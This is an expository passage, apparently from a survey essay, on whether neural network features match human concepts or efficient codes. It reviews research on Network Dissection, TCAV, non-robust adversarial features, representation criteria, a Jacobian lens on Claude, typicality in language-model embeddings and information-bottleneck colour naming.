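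Minimising description length can rule out combination features that maximising sparsity would favour. If the three shapes and three colours are independent and equally common, naming a shape and a colour takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 ≈ 3.17 bits, and naming one of the nine combinations takes the same number, log₂ 9. The nine-element dictionary doesn't shorten the description of each picture, and it has three more directions to describe, so the six-element dictionary gives a shorter total description.

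The principle also gives a reason to prefer dictionaries that use fewer elements, provided they reconstruct the data equally well. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) reports that its method reconstructed small photographs better than a standard penalty did, using fewer elements, and infers that the total description is shorter.

But the best dictionary then depends on the data, and it can change with the number of pictures even if the network stays the same. Suppose most squares are blue, and naming combinations saves 0.1 bits per picture. If each direction is stored as 768 16-bit numbers, the three extra directions take 36,864 bits, and the nine-element dictionary becomes better after about 369,000 pictures (unless the smaller dictionary's code can describe the same correlation in fewer bits). Different axes for the same plane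 can also give descriptions of almost equal length, so description length may not be enough to decide between them.

The shortest description of a layer also doesn't have to match the information the rest of the network uses. A dictionary, like a probe, depends only on the layer's activations, so it would be the same whether the later layers use colour and shape separately or only check for blue squares.

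## Whether features are human concepts

A dictionary element can have a simple description, like "blue square", even if the rest of the network never reads it. Freiesleben therefore requires two things before he says that a part of a model represents a concept:

1. Coactivation: the part is active when the input is an instance of the concept.
2. Functional role: removing or changing the part removes or changes the role that the concept plays in the prediction.

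These requirements follow from what people do with concepts. Someone with the concept of a metro can tell which railways are metros, and a child who has learned addition can solve new problems. Freiesleben allows that people can have a concept to different degrees, since a child may be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones.

In the earlier three-unit network, units 1 and 3 both coactivate with circles, but only unit 1 has the functional role, because the later layers read the shape from it alone. If the later layers could read the shape from either unit, only the pair together would pass the test.

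### Units that match human concepts

Network Dissection, which compares a unit's activity with image regions that people labelled, tests for coactivation. It marks the 0.5% of image locations where a unit is most active, and then calculates

IoU = (area in both the marked and the labelled region) / (area in either)

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its intersection over union (IoU) score is above 0.04. Freiesleben finds the results weak. The best examples score only about 0.3. Even in the ResNet, which had the most matches, only about a quarter of the labelled concepts match any unit, and up to 37 units match "airplane".

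The low scores are partly due to the method. Suppose airplanes cover 2% of the labelled area. A unit that responds only to airplanes still marks just 0.5% of the area, so it can't score above 0.25. An unrelated unit would score about 0.004, so 0.04 is well above chance. The 37 airplane units are a bigger problem for the idea that each concept has its own unit.

Freiesleben cites ablations as evidence about the functional role. Removing a unit lowered accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average and by 50% in an extreme case. He expects that removing all 37 airplane units would do only minor damage, but this is a guess. The AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues studied suggests otherwise, since removing a few well-chosen units greatly lowered accuracy on a class. Their bed unit, whose removal mainly lowered accuracy on bedrooms and youth hostels, comes fairly close to passing both parts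 of the test.

Olah and colleagues based their case for concepts in single units on activation maximisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image step by step until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. The resulting pictures can look like wheels or dog heads, but one unit produced cat heads, car fronts or bee bodies, depending on the starting image and the exact objective. Freiesleben adds that people tend to see human concepts in ambiguous pictures, and that such pictures provide no information about a unit's functional role. Olah and colleagues do have some evidence about functional role, because they also traced how units for windows, car bodies and wheels feed into a unit for cars. However, this evidence covers the units' effects on the next layers, not on the final prediction.

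Even a perfect match doesn't settle which concept the unit represents. In *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, Räz (2022) distinguishes a concept's extension, the set of things it applies to, from its meaning, which includes its connections to other concepts (a cat is an animal, has four legs, and so on). Matching images or regions identifies only part of an extension. For example, a unit that matches regions containing airplanes might represent "airplane" or "tube with wings". Network Dissection also chooses from a fixed list of human concepts, so it returns the best match on the list even if the unit responds to something that isn't on it. Räz recommends applying several methods to the same network and trusting a concept more when they agree. This helps against errors specific to one method, but not if all the methods look only for human concepts.

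Freiesleben's conclusion against single units is also based partly on experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who added a term to the loss function to encourage or discourage units that respond to one class. Discouraging these units could improve accuracy, and encouraging them reduced it. So networks don't need units for single classes, though they might still have units for things that many classes share, like beds and wheels.

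### Human concepts in whole layers

Freiesleben finds better evidence for human concepts when he looks at whole layers. A method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) works like this:

1. Collect some images that show a concept, such as the colour red, and some that don't.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the layer's activations for the two groups.
3. Take the direction at right angles to the boundary between them as the concept's vector.
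4. Measure how moving the activations along this direction changes the network's predictions.

One classifier used the colour red to recognise fire engines, and another associated aprons with women. In these cases a direction in the layer roughly passes both parts of the test. But the example images may have several things in common. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, the vector for "basketball" may instead be a vector for "orange".

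Transfer learning, which reuses a trained network for a new task, is evidence that networks learn general features, but those features needn't be human concepts. Freiesleben imagines a network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes. It could use their shapes, cues like shoelaces, a fine texture typical of sweaters that people ignore, or the backgrounds that happen to appear in the training photographs. Successful transfer only rules out a network that relies entirely on accidents like the backgrounds. Freiesleben speculates that the useful concepts people don't use far outnumber the ones they do.

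### Learning from changes that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) provided the best-known evidence for non-human features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often invisibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues argued that these changes often affect properties that do predict the label, whereas many researchers had treated the errors as flaws in the networks.

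They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each input, so here the word means a property of the input. If the label y is 1 or −1, a feature is useful when it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this is still true after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition. For example, suppose that each of 10,000 pixels is brighter than a neutral value by 0.005 in cat pictures and darker by 0.005 in dog pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pixel also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, so a single pixel is almost no help in telling cats from dogs. But the sum over all pixels averages 50 above neutral for cats and 50 below for dogs, with a noise standard deviation of 20, so its sign identifies the animal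 correctly more than 99% of the time. Darkening every pixel by 0.01, which nobody would notice, lowers the sum by 100, and a classifier that uses the sum would then label nearly every cat a dog.

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and change the image slightly so that the classifier assigns it to that class.
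3. Label the changed image with the target class. A picture that still looks like a dog may now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on normal images with their correct labels.

In one version, they chose the target class at random, so what people can see in the images was almost unrelated to the labels. In the other, each class always had the same target, so the visible content was misleading. If all dogs have the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call a normal dog a cat. The new networks had these accuracies:

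| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the small changes must have contained patterns that also occur in normal images and help to classify them. The patterns weren't specific to one network either. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other architectures on changes made for a ResNet-50, and the architectures that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the same kind of adversarial example.

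Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, starting with a network that had been through adversarial training and building images that kept mainly the features it used. Ordinary training on those images produced a classifier with good accuracy and considerable resistance to adversarial changes. They conclude that ears and tails are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive property, which is close to the code view.

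### How well the result has held up

Some visible features may have influenced the experiment with random targets. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the changed CIFAR-10 images using only robust features, and it classified 23.5% of normal images correctly. With fixed targets it got 6.8%, which is below chance. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%.) The result with fixed targets is therefore more convincing, as Ilyas and colleagues agree.

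Other adversarial examples seem to be errors. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes that fool one network but not a group of others. His examples fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, while examples made by the standard method fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on his examples, labeled with fixed target classes, classified only 2.5% of normal images correctly. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

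Nakkiran repeated the original experiment with different kinds of small changes. With one kind, the new network gave the correct label for 23.7% of normal images and the misleading label that matched the visible content for 40.4%. With another, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. Networks can therefore learn from invisible patterns, but they don't always prefer them to visible ones.

A different question is whether non-robust features are useful for anything except supervised classification. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, built robust and non-robust versions of image datasets from supervised networks, and then trained other networks on them in several ways. Contrastive learning teaches a network to give altered copies of the same image similar representations, and diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. Neither uses labels, so the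 researchers trained a linear probe on the resulting representations. These are the accuracies on Tiny-ImageNet, as a share of what the same method achieves with normal images:

| Training method | Robust version | Non-robust version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 88% | 65% |
| Contrastive | 78% | 7% |
| Diffusion | 86% | 14% |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training and not real features. This counts against the idea that any good learner would find non-robust features. But it is consistent with the code view, under which features should depend on the training objective. The comparison also covers only the non-robust features of supervised networks, and contrastive networks may have non-human features of their own.

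Superposition might explain adversarial examples even in a network whose features are all human concepts. If features overlap, small changes to many of them can add up to a lot of interference. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) report that changing superposition in toy models changes robustness, and vice versa. So the existence of adversarial examples is only weak evidence of non-human features, and the case for such features depends on experiments where new networks learn from the adversarial changes.

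The two explanations can also be combined. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less superposition. On synthetic data with known features, the network abandoned exactly the non-robust ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the number of effective features in some networks.

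### Concept proxies

A feature can be a functional concept proxy rather than a concept. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, uses this term for something that plays the same causal role as a concept in a certain set of tasks, but not in some task outside that set. He says that even an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", although its designers put it there. Deep networks are special because they develop proxies themselves.

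Boge asks more of concepts than Freiesleben does. He wants them to be recombinable, so that a dog that sees another dog as a threat one day can see it as a hunting partner the next. They should also be usable when their object is absent, and open to new connections, as when a biology student's vague idea of epigenetics grows over a course. He doubts that training on a single fixed loss function produces this flexibility. A network might recognise dogs, for example, without having learned that dogs have legs and fur, and then fail on a new problem that requires this connection. (He expects the case for real concepts to become stronger as systems handle more kinds of input.)

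The second half of his title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues. Researchers use the name for networks that succeed by exploiting accidental patterns in the data. Boge is concerned with the opposite case, in which a network succeeds by using features that hold generally but that people have no concept for. Scientists could then make accurate predictions without understanding. His examples include AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures very accurately but, as one specialist remarked, hasn't directly improved our understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

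In 2020, the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked whether such features are real patterns in the world or artefacts of how networks process data. If they are real, the lack of a human name for them may be a limitation of our vocabulary and not a defect in the network. They might even matter for the debate about natural kinds, which are categories that exist independently of human purposes, like the chemical elements. One test is whether a feature still predicts well with new instruments, data and training methods. The non-robust image features that Li and colleagues studied do badly on this test. The case is stronger for features that help predict the structures of new proteins.

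### Why information isn't yet meaning

People can apply a concept wrongly, for example by taking a cheetah for a leopard. Mutual information does not measure whether a concept is applied correctly. Suppose that leopards and elephants are equally common, and a classifier calls every leopard an elephant and every elephant a leopard. Its output has 1 bit of mutual information with the correct label, which is the maximum, even though every answer is wrong.

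In 1981, the philosopher Fred Dretske ran into this problem when he tried to base a theory of knowledge and meaning on information. In his account, a signal carries the information that something is a leopard only if the signal makes this certain. But then no signal can carry false information. If a unit responds to both leopards and leopard-print sofas, its response carries only the information "leopard or leopard-print sofa", which is true whenever the unit responds. We can call its response to a sofa a mistake only if we have a reason to think the unit is supposed to indicate leopards.

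Dretske later looked for this reason in the functions that a state acquires through evolution or learning. Training could give a hidden unit a similar function, because the loss function penalises the answer "leopard" for a sofa. But if the training data contained no leopard-print sofas, a unit for "leopard" and a unit for "leopard or leopard-print sofa" would have reduced the loss equally. So a unit's training history may not determine which of the two it is supposed to indicate.

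In 2019, the neuroscientist Romain Brette criticised the coding metaphor for a different reason. An experimenter who shows an animal pictures can match the activity of some neurons to the pictures, but the rest of the brain receives only that activity. So being able to decode a property from neurons doesn't show that the brain treats their activity as representing that property.

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed criteria for representation in language models that address both objections. To represent a property, a component must carry information about it, the model must use this information for its task, and it must be possible to make the component misrepresent the property. In the three-unit network, if one shows a square but sets unit 1 to 1, the later layers output "circle". This is stronger evidence than an ablation, because general damage can make answers worse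 but rarely produces the specific wrong answer that fits the changed property.

Some of the disagreement is also about the word "representation". In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), Duede distinguishes a relational sense, in which one thing stands for another, from a functional sense, which covers patterns of activation in networks and brains. Showing that a pattern has a role in a network's processing is not enough to show that it stands for something in the world.

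### Whether a code can be a concept

A feature can be both a code and a concept. Any concept in a brain or a computer has to be stored in some physical code, and a code becomes a way of sorting things when something uses it to sort them. By Freiesleben's definition, a network arguably has a concept if it can reliably separate leopards from elephants it hasn't seen before. By Boge's stricter standard, it also has to be able to recombine this concept with others and revise it.

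Human concepts can look like efficient codes. Räz describes work by Zaslavsky and colleagues on the colour terms of different languages. Some languages divide colours into a few broad categories and others into many narrow ones, and these divisions closely match those the information bottleneck predicts for different degrees of compression. Changing the number of terms can shift the boundaries of all the categories, so each colour concept depends on the rest of the code. Räz suggests that the concepts in a network layer may depend on one another in the same way, but colours are an unusually simple case because the categories barely overlap and form no hierarchy.

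The disagreement between the concept view and the code view is therefore better stated as a question about which code a network uses. The network may group inputs as people do or differently, and it may store a human category in one unit, along one direction, or only in a combination that later layers have to untangle. Researchers can measure how closely the groupings agree by comparing a network's categories with people's.

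### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, even where the two seem to match. They propose inventing words for machine concepts that people should learn and for human concepts that machines should learn. Researchers once found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept something like "sentiment_M", as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

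Their demonstration adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding. One such word controls the length of answers, and another makes them more varied. A third refers to the model's own concept of a good answer. People can use this word in a prompt and study what the model produces.

They answer several objections:

- Larger models may come to share our concepts anyway. Hewitt and colleagues reply that adversarial examples will probably persist, and that systems with superhuman abilities will likely have more concepts that people lack.
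- Existing words may be enough, since one can describe almost anything at length. They reply that a short word is easier to reuse and combine, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse".
- A complete map of a model's circuits might make new words unnecessary. They reply that biologists have mapped every neural connection of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't properly understand how it works.

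A new word makes a concept easier to refer to but doesn't explain it, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. They think new words help most with concepts just beyond what people already understand. That probably excludes many non-robust features, because people can't perceive the patterns the words would refer to.

A more promising case is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in it that human players lacked, and taught them to four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title. Hewitt and colleagues cite this as proof that the concepts were alien but learnable. Four players are a small sample, and someone can learn to choose AlphaZero's moves in similar positions without sorting positions exactly as AlphaZero does. But if the players can use such a concept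 and explain it to others, it has become a human concept by Freiesleben's definition, just as *smartphone* did.

### Activations that a model can put into words

For language models, one can also ask how much of an activation pattern corresponds to existing words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this for several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, with a method called the Jacobian lens:

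1. Take the residual stream at some layer and position, and calculate how a small change to it would affect the last layer's residual stream, at that position and at later ones.
2. Average these effects over many positions and 1,000 prompts. The result is one matrix J for each layer.
3. For a given residual stream vector h, calculate softmax(W · norm(Jh)), where W contains the model's output weights. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

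The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later. In one test, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Midway through the sentence, the top words included "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote neither.

Each token has a direction in the layer. The J-space is the set of combinations of a few of these directions, usually at most 25. To measure how much of a concept lies in the J-space, the researchers recorded the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

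They then asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item, such as rugby for soccer. Swapping the token directions put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time, compared with 59% for swapping only the J-space parts of the concept vectors and 5% for swapping only the remainders. When the researchers also kept the J-space fixed in all later processing, swapping the remainders had no effect. These swaps produce the kind of misrepresentation that Harding requires, so the J-space part is a good candidate for a representation of the concept, at least for naming it.

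This is less surprising than it sounds, because the method selects directions by their effect on the model's words. The researchers also rescaled all the changes to the same size, which enlarged the J-space part about fourfold relative to the remainder. The 6–7% doesn't measure how much of a concept is human, since even 16 directions chosen for the best fit from 100,000 random ones would account for about 4% of the variance in a space with 8,000 dimensions.

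The remaining 93% can also contain ordinary concepts. The model correctly continued a passage written in the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top words while the model was reading. It did appear when the researchers asked the model when the events took place. The model used the tense in both cases, but had it ready to put into words only when the question required it. The lens also can't identify a concept that has no word, because it can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary.

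## Comparing learned categories with human ones

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people how well various things fit their categories. People considered an orange a better example of a fruit than a squash, for instance. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) uses data from her experiments and a similar one to compare human categories with the vectors that language models assign to words. The researchers conclude that models draw roughly the same boundaries between categories as people do, miss much of the structure inside them, and compress more efficiently than people.

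### Boundaries between categories

The data consist of 48 items in 8 categories from 1973, 552 items in 10 categories from 1975, and 449 items in 18 categories from a 1978 study by McCloskey and Glucksberg. Shani and colleagues report a total of 1,049 items in 34 categories, although the three category counts add up to 36.

They tested more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Most were decoder-only models like Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The others included encoders like BERT, which use the words on both sides of a position, and the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector, served as baselines. For each model, the researchers did the following:

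1. Get a vector for each item, either from the model's input embeddings or from a hidden layer while the model reads a sentence like "This is a robin." If the item has several tokens, average their vectors.
2. Divide the vectors into as many clusters as there are human categories, using k-means. This algorithm looks for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between the vectors and the centres of their clusters.
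3. Compare the clusters with the human categories by adjusted mutual information (AMI). This is the mutual information between the two groupings, corrected for chance and rescaled, so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings.

The average AMI was about 0.45 for the input embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size. Larger models did no better in English, but they did do better on items machine-translated into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. Shani and colleagues think this is because small models see too little text in those languages.

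In checkpoints of OLMo-7B, AMI rose from almost zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. It then improved slowly, while the best-matching layer moved from the 29th to the 23rd. So the model learned most of the category boundaries early, without being given the categories.

The models' categories seem to match human ones better than chance, but how much better is less clear. A table in the appendix lists AMI scores for the input embeddings of most of the models, and none is above 0.29. Llama 3.1 70B scores below 0.04 on all three datasets. The same table contains negative values for normalised mutual information, which can't be negative, so at least part of it must be wrong. The figure of 0.55 is also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose each model's best layer using the same human categories they used to score it.

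### Typical and untypical examples

To test the structure inside categories, Shani and colleagues calculated the cosine between each item's vector and the vector for its category name, such as "robin" and "bird". They then correlated these cosines with people's ratings of how typical the items are. These are some of the rank correlations for the input embeddings:

| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
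|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.01 |

Most decoder-only models scored below 0.2. The layers that separated the categories best often scored even lower on typicality. BERT-large, for example, fell to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. Shani and colleagues infer that models encode flat associations between items and category labels, without the graded structure that makes human categories useful.

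This goes further than the evidence. A cosine is a very restricted decoder with no weights to learn, so a low correlation only means that typicality can't be read from the angle between two vectors. A trained probe might still find it, just as a probe with a hidden layer can find the colour in the two-unit network. Word2Vec's training depends directly on how well vectors line up, while next-token prediction puts much less pressure on the input embeddings of "robin" and "bird" to point in the same direction. Many items also consist of several tokens (2.19 on average for Llama), so an item's input vector may be an average of word fragments, such as "rob" and "in". That average may represent the item poorly, even though Shani and colleagues report that token counts don't correlate with their results.

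*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) revisits typicality using sparse autoencoders on models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The paper notes that its typicality results are limited to the concepts, items and kinds of judgement in the human datasets. The original study has the same limitation.

### The efficiency score

The claim about efficiency is based on a score for any grouping C of a set of items X:

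L = I(X;C) + β · (average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its cluster)

A lower score is better. The first term is the number of bits the cluster label provides about an item's identity, and the second is the spread within clusters. The score is related to the information bottleneck but has no target Y, so a cluster's items only have to be close together and don't have to help predict anything.

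If |X| is the number of items and |c| the number in cluster c, the first term is

I(X;C) = log₂|X| − (1/|X|) Σ |c| log₂|c|

With eight items, log₂|X| is 3 bits. Two clusters of four give

3 − (4 · 2 + 4 · 2)/8 = 1 bit

and clusters of six and two give

3 − (6 · 2.585 + 2 · 1)/8 ≈ 0.81 bits

For eight items, the first term is 0 bits if they form a single cluster and 3 bits if each has its own cluster. The term depends only on cluster sizes, so swapping a robin for a chair leaves it unchanged. The spread therefore has to penalise groupings that make no sense.

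Shani and colleagues set β to 1 and compared the human categories with k-means clusters of each model's vectors. The k-means clusters scored lower for every model and number of clusters they tried. They conclude that language models optimise for statistical compression, whereas people keep "inefficient" categories because these allow more flexible reasoning.

### Why human categories start at a disadvantage

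The comparison was based on the spread of both groupings in the model's embedding space. For a given number of clusters, k-means is designed to minimise this spread. People did not choose their categories to minimise it, so the human categories would almost certainly have a larger spread even if people were perfectly efficient by their own standards.

Suppose a model places six animals on a line: robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 7, trout at 8, salmon at 9 and tuna at 10. With two clusters, k-means puts the penguin with the fish. Now suppose that in a person's mind the penguin is at 2 and everything else is in the same place. Both groupings can be scored in both spaces:

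| Grouping | First term | Spread, model's space | Spread, person's space | L, model's space | L, person's space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and fish | 1.00 | 5.11 | 0.67 | 6.11 | 1.67 |
| Penguin with the fish | 0.92 | 0.92 | 6.54 | 1.83 | 7.46 |

Each grouping is efficient only in the space it came from. Someone who looked only at the model's space, as Shani and colleagues did, would conclude that people are bad at compression.

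An untrained model would probably score better than people in this comparison too, because even k-means clusters of random vectors have less spread than a grouping that ignores the vectors. The comparison therefore can't show what training optimises.

The first term can also make human categories score worse for reasons unrelated to how people think. The 1973 data have an average of six items in each of eight categories. If every category has exactly six, the first term is 3 bits, the highest possible value for eight clusters. K-means usually produces clusters of unequal size, which give a lower value. But the experimenters chose how many birds and vegetables to include in their lists, and a different list would change the value without any change in human concepts.

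Another problem is that the score adds bits to squared distances. Doubling the length of all of a model's vectors would quadruple the spread but leave the first term unchanged. Unless the vectors have been put on a common scale, a difference in L between two models may therefore reflect only a difference in vector length. This weakens the comparisons between models, including the finding that encoders are more efficient than decoders.

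A fair test would score both groupings in both spaces, as in the table, or in a space that neither grouping was fitted to. One could build such a space from similarity judgements by a separate group of people and a separate model. The groupings would need the same number of clusters with similar sizes, and a model with random weights would show how much of the result is due to k-means. A better test would also use categories that the model itself applies, which one could get by asking it to sort the items, as the experimenters did with people. In this study, k-means produced the clusters, and there is no evidence that any model uses them.

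### Human colour names are close to the optimum

The work on colour terms that Räz describes comes to the opposite conclusion, that human categories are highly efficient. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues treat naming a colour as a communication problem. A speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener tries to work out the colour from the word. A good set of colour terms lets the listener guess accurately without requiring the speaker to make too many distinctions. With M for what the speaker has in mind, W for the word and Y for the colour itself, the best set of terms minimises

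I(M;W) − βI(W;Y)

This is the bottleneck objective, with words in place of a hidden layer. M is a blurred region around a single colour, because people can't distinguish very similar shades. The researchers defined this blur in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive. When β is 1 or less, the best vocabulary has one word. As β rises, the categories split one after another and the vocabulary grows.

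Their data came from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, and from a similar study of American English. For each language, they chose the best-fitting β and measured how far the language was from the optimum for that β. The average deviation was 0.18, compared with 0.70 for an alternative theory that measures complexity by counting colour terms. The categories were also similar to the optimal ones. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average distance was 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the alternative.

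The model has some freedom to fit the data, because the researchers used the naming data itself to estimate how often people need to refer to each colour. To guard against overfitting, they estimated these frequencies from some of the languages and tested the model on the others. All languages shared one set of frequencies, and only β varied between them. The journal version, *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), by Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, concludes that efficient compression explains much of the variation between languages.

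*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applied the same theory to names for household containers and found that they too were near-optimal, in all four naming conditions it examined. Containers are much closer than colours to the furniture and vegetables in Rosch's experiments, so the difference between colours and objects probably doesn't explain the conflict with Shani and colleagues.

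Artificial networks can also develop efficient colour terms without learning them from people. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks to play a game in which one had to signal to the other which colour it had been given. The resulting vocabularies balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. This result depended on the networks communicating in discrete symbols, like words. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) reports that networks also developed efficient systems when they both communicated and passed their vocabulary on to new learners.

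If human-like categories arise because a message has to fit into a few discrete symbols, such as words, there is less reason to expect them in a hidden layer, which passes on thousands of continuous numbers. That would weaken the case for the concept view. However, a language model has to output words, so it could use words as people do even if its hidden layers are organised differently.

### Language models as colour namers

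In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) tested how 39 language models use colour words. They gave each model the red, green and blue values of 330 colour chips, one chip at a time, and had it choose from 14 English colour terms. Some models could also receive the colours as images.

Many models matched English colour categories poorly, even though they were trained on huge amounts of English. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions usually did better, and Gemini 2.0 and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B came close to English speakers. But Llama 3.3 70B didn't, despite its size and instruction training. The instruction-tuned Olmo 2 32B produced categories closer to those of Mayoruna, a language in the World Color Survey, than to those of English. In checkpoints of Olmo 2 32B, the match with English improved only slightly during the main stage of training,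 then jumped within the first 1,000 steps of the next stage, whose data included instruction-following examples. The model may have had the colour distinctions earlier without applying them to this task.

A model that names colours like an English speaker may just be imitating English. To find out whether models prefer efficient categories in general, Imel and Zaslavsky ran a version of the game of telephone:

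1. Assign made-up words like "tovo" and "feglu" to randomly chosen colours, with six examples for each word.
2. Show these examples to a model, and have it label all 330 chips. The prompt calls the three numbers "features" and doesn't mention colour.
3. Pick new examples at random from the model's answers, and show them to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the earlier ones.
4. Repeat for up to 13 generations.

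A learner's preferences build up over generations, because each generation fills in the gaps in its own way. When people learned vocabularies this way in an earlier experiment, random vocabularies turned into systems that resembled real languages. The same happened with the four models that Imel and Zaslavsky tested, whose vocabularies came close to the bottleneck optimum after about four generations. Gemini's final vocabularies were as varied in complexity as those of human languages and more efficient than the ones people had produced. Gemma, Qwen and Llama ended up with simpler systems. With 14 words, a model has to keep track of 84 examples, and most of the models couldn't.

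Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models aren't merely imitating their training data. The made-up words rule out simple copying of English terms, but a model could recognise three numbers between 0 and 1 as a colour and fall back on the categories it already knows. Their results give this explanation some support. When they described the colours with CIELAB coordinates, which fit human perception better but are probably much rarer in text, even the four best models struggled to name them in English. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore used only red, green and blue values in the telephone experiment.

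A check with unfamiliar shapes avoids this problem. Gemini had four made-up words for circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Its categories also became more compact over the generations. But the check covered only one model and didn't measure the efficiency of the results.

### How people can be both efficient and inefficient

The colour studies and Shani and colleagues use the word "efficient" for different things:

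| | Colour naming | Shani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where distances come from | Human colour perception | The model's embeddings |
| What a category should preserve | Information about the intended colour | Closeness of the items' vectors |
| Weight of each item | How often people need to refer to it | Equal |
| Value of β | Chosen for each language | 1 |
| What human categories have to match | The best possible vocabulary | K-means clusters in the model's space |

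People can be near-optimal in one study and inefficient in the other without contradiction, because a set of categories is efficient only relative to a space, a purpose and a set of frequencies. English colour terms would probably also look inefficient if one measured their spread in the embedding space of a model that arranges colours differently.

The colour studies measure efficiency in a space based on human perception, which favours human categories. This makes sense if the question is whether languages suit their speakers, but the results don't show that human categories are efficient in an absolute sense. Imel and Zaslavsky also scored the models in this space, so Gemini's efficient vocabularies are fairly strong evidence that it names colours in a human-like way, whatever the reason. They are not evidence about its hidden layers, since Imel and Zaslavsky only examined the words it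 chose.

A good compression score therefore can't show whether a network has human concepts. The bottleneck favours human-like categories when the distances, needs and limits are human-like, but with other distances or needs, an equally efficient code can group things in ways that no language does.

### Two findings about efficiency and performance

Shani and colleagues also tested whether models with better efficiency scores do better on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Among 13 instruction-tuned models, they found no significant correlation (r = −0.20, p = 0.51). Gemma 2 9B had the worst efficiency score but the best exam result, while Llama 3.1 8B had the best efficiency score and the third-best exam result. Shani and colleagues take this as support for the idea that compression and capability are separate. But Conklin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between performance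 and optimality, their measure of compression, in a larger set of models.

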